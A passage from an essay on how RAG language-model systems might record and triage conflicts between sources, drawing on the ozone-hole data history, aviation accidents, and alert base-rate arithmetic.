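Most of this account comes from NASA scientists defending their own work, but the conference summary supports their claim that they had found the low values before the British published. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, concludes that the popular story is mostly true, except that some people at NASA had noticed the low values. He blames poor communication between research groups for much of the delay. One of the British scientists wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm their low readings. His letter went to a center that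 didn't manage the satellite, and NASA was about nine months behind in processing the data anyway.

Joseph Farman, who led the British work, was less forgiving. In an interview that a reader quotes in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's post, Farman said NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data, but nobody had set up a message showing how much it was disregarding. He gave NASA credit for not deleting the readings.

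The case supports keeping data that a rule rejects, since NASA could return to its readings and correct them. It also shows that a later check against a second source can delay a correct answer if the second source is wrong. The South Pole station seemed more trustworthy because its readings looked normal.

### What to record

A useful record lets someone reconstruct a decision and notice when similar decisions become more common. The software around the model should write this record, because models often leave conflicts out of their answers.

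Some retrieval systems already calculate part of what is needed to hold a source back and report the conflict. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TCR, which gives three scores for each question. One measures whether the document is about the same subject as the question, another whether its facts are consistent, and the third whether the model could answer from memory. TCR converts the scores into extra input for the model, which then writes the answer. With TCR, misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting. TCR scored an F1 of 84.3 on conflict detection, compared with 71.2 for prompting. The scores let a developer see why the model favored a source, but users see them only if the designer displays them.

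The table shows what a full record might contain for the X-ray and where each part already exists:

| Part of the record | X-ray example | Existing version |
|---|---|---|
| The dropped source | The radiology report | ReliabilityRAG's graph identifies the documents it removes |
| Its contents | "Clear evidence of pneumonia" | NASA kept the flagged readings |
| The rule that dropped it | Prefer images to text | NASA flagged ozone readings below 180 units |
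| How close the decision was | 0.62 for the image, 0.58 for the report | SABER estimates the reliability of each answer, and TCR scores the conflict |
| How often the system drops each source | Reports in 2% of cases last month and 9% this month | NASA's team noticed the jump in flags |

ReliabilityRAG, SABER and TCR produce this information to choose or improve an answer. A designer who wanted a log would have to save this information, add the missing parts and count the decisions over time. For language models, the complete record is therefore a proposal that combines parts that work separately.

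A log can be useful even if the user doesn't see it immediately. The inoperative alert on the 737 MAX mattered largely because mechanics had no message to trace. But a log also stores whatever the system rejected, including private information. After a wrong-patient error, the log could contain another patient's report, so a hospital would have to restrict who can read it.

### Too many alerts

The main practical objection to reporting conflicts is that most reports will be false alarms. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, and in 10 of them the source it dropped was right about something important. A detector that catches 90% of these anomalies finds 9. If it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 9,990 cases, it adds about 200 more alerts:

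$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 209$$

Only one alert in 23 is real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. This problem is easy to miss on a benchmark. Ye and colleagues paired each statement in their data with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement, so contradictions were far more common than real anomalies would be in most systems.

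The BEA cites research showing that operators may disregard warnings that are rare and unreliable. It suggests that brief, harmless stall warnings in turbulence had made pilots less likely to believe a real one.

Running a second test on the 209 alerts would leave about 12, 8 of them real, if it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently. But the two tests might make the same mistakes, and the second could be as misleading as the South Pole station. It is safer to use the second test to decide which alerts people see first and to keep the rest in the log.

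### Sampling, stakes and trends

A system can record every conflict and have people review only a random sample. Reviewing 20 of the 209 alerts gives about a 60% chance of finding at least one real anomaly, and a rough estimate of how many alerts are false. Twenty cases drawn at random from all 10,000 would have only a 2% chance of including a real anomaly.

Aviation regulators already use sampling, and its limits are familiar. Before the crash of flight 447, French inspectors checked about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year. If a problem occurs on one flight in a thousand, 80 checks have about an 8% chance of including a flight where it occurs. Crews also knew what inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly. The inspections had produced no specific comments, although an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

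Another approach is to rank conflicts by how much harm a mistake could do, so that a disputed drug dose comes before a disputed film director. The designer should base the ranking on what the answer is for rather than on the models' own warnings, which often don't become more frequent when the stakes are higher. BEA found that the relevant safety reports were harder for the French regulator to pick out because it received so many, of very mixed severity. This is evidence that leaving reports unsorted causes problems, but it doesn't show how well ranking would fix them.

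Monitoring trends works best when many conflicts have the same cause. In the example above, chance alone would make the number of false alarms vary by about 14 from one batch of 10,000 to the next. If a faulty source raised the number of real anomalies from 10 to 100, the total would rise from about 209 to 288, which would be easy to notice, but an increase from 10 to 12 would be too small to notice. Trend monitoring would be good at catching a broken sensor or a website that starts publishing false information, but not a single false article about a stab wound.

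This method worked in the ozone case, where a sudden increase in flags prompted NASA's team to investigate. But a single case can't show how often it works, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested whether people who monitored their scores over time caught more errors.

The method also depends on tracking the right problem. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had been tracking cases of frozen airspeed probes for some time before flight 447, and Air France fitted the first improved probes to one of its aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before the flight. In the same incidents, crews weren't using the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but nobody had identified that as a risk, because the procedure existed and the earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths.
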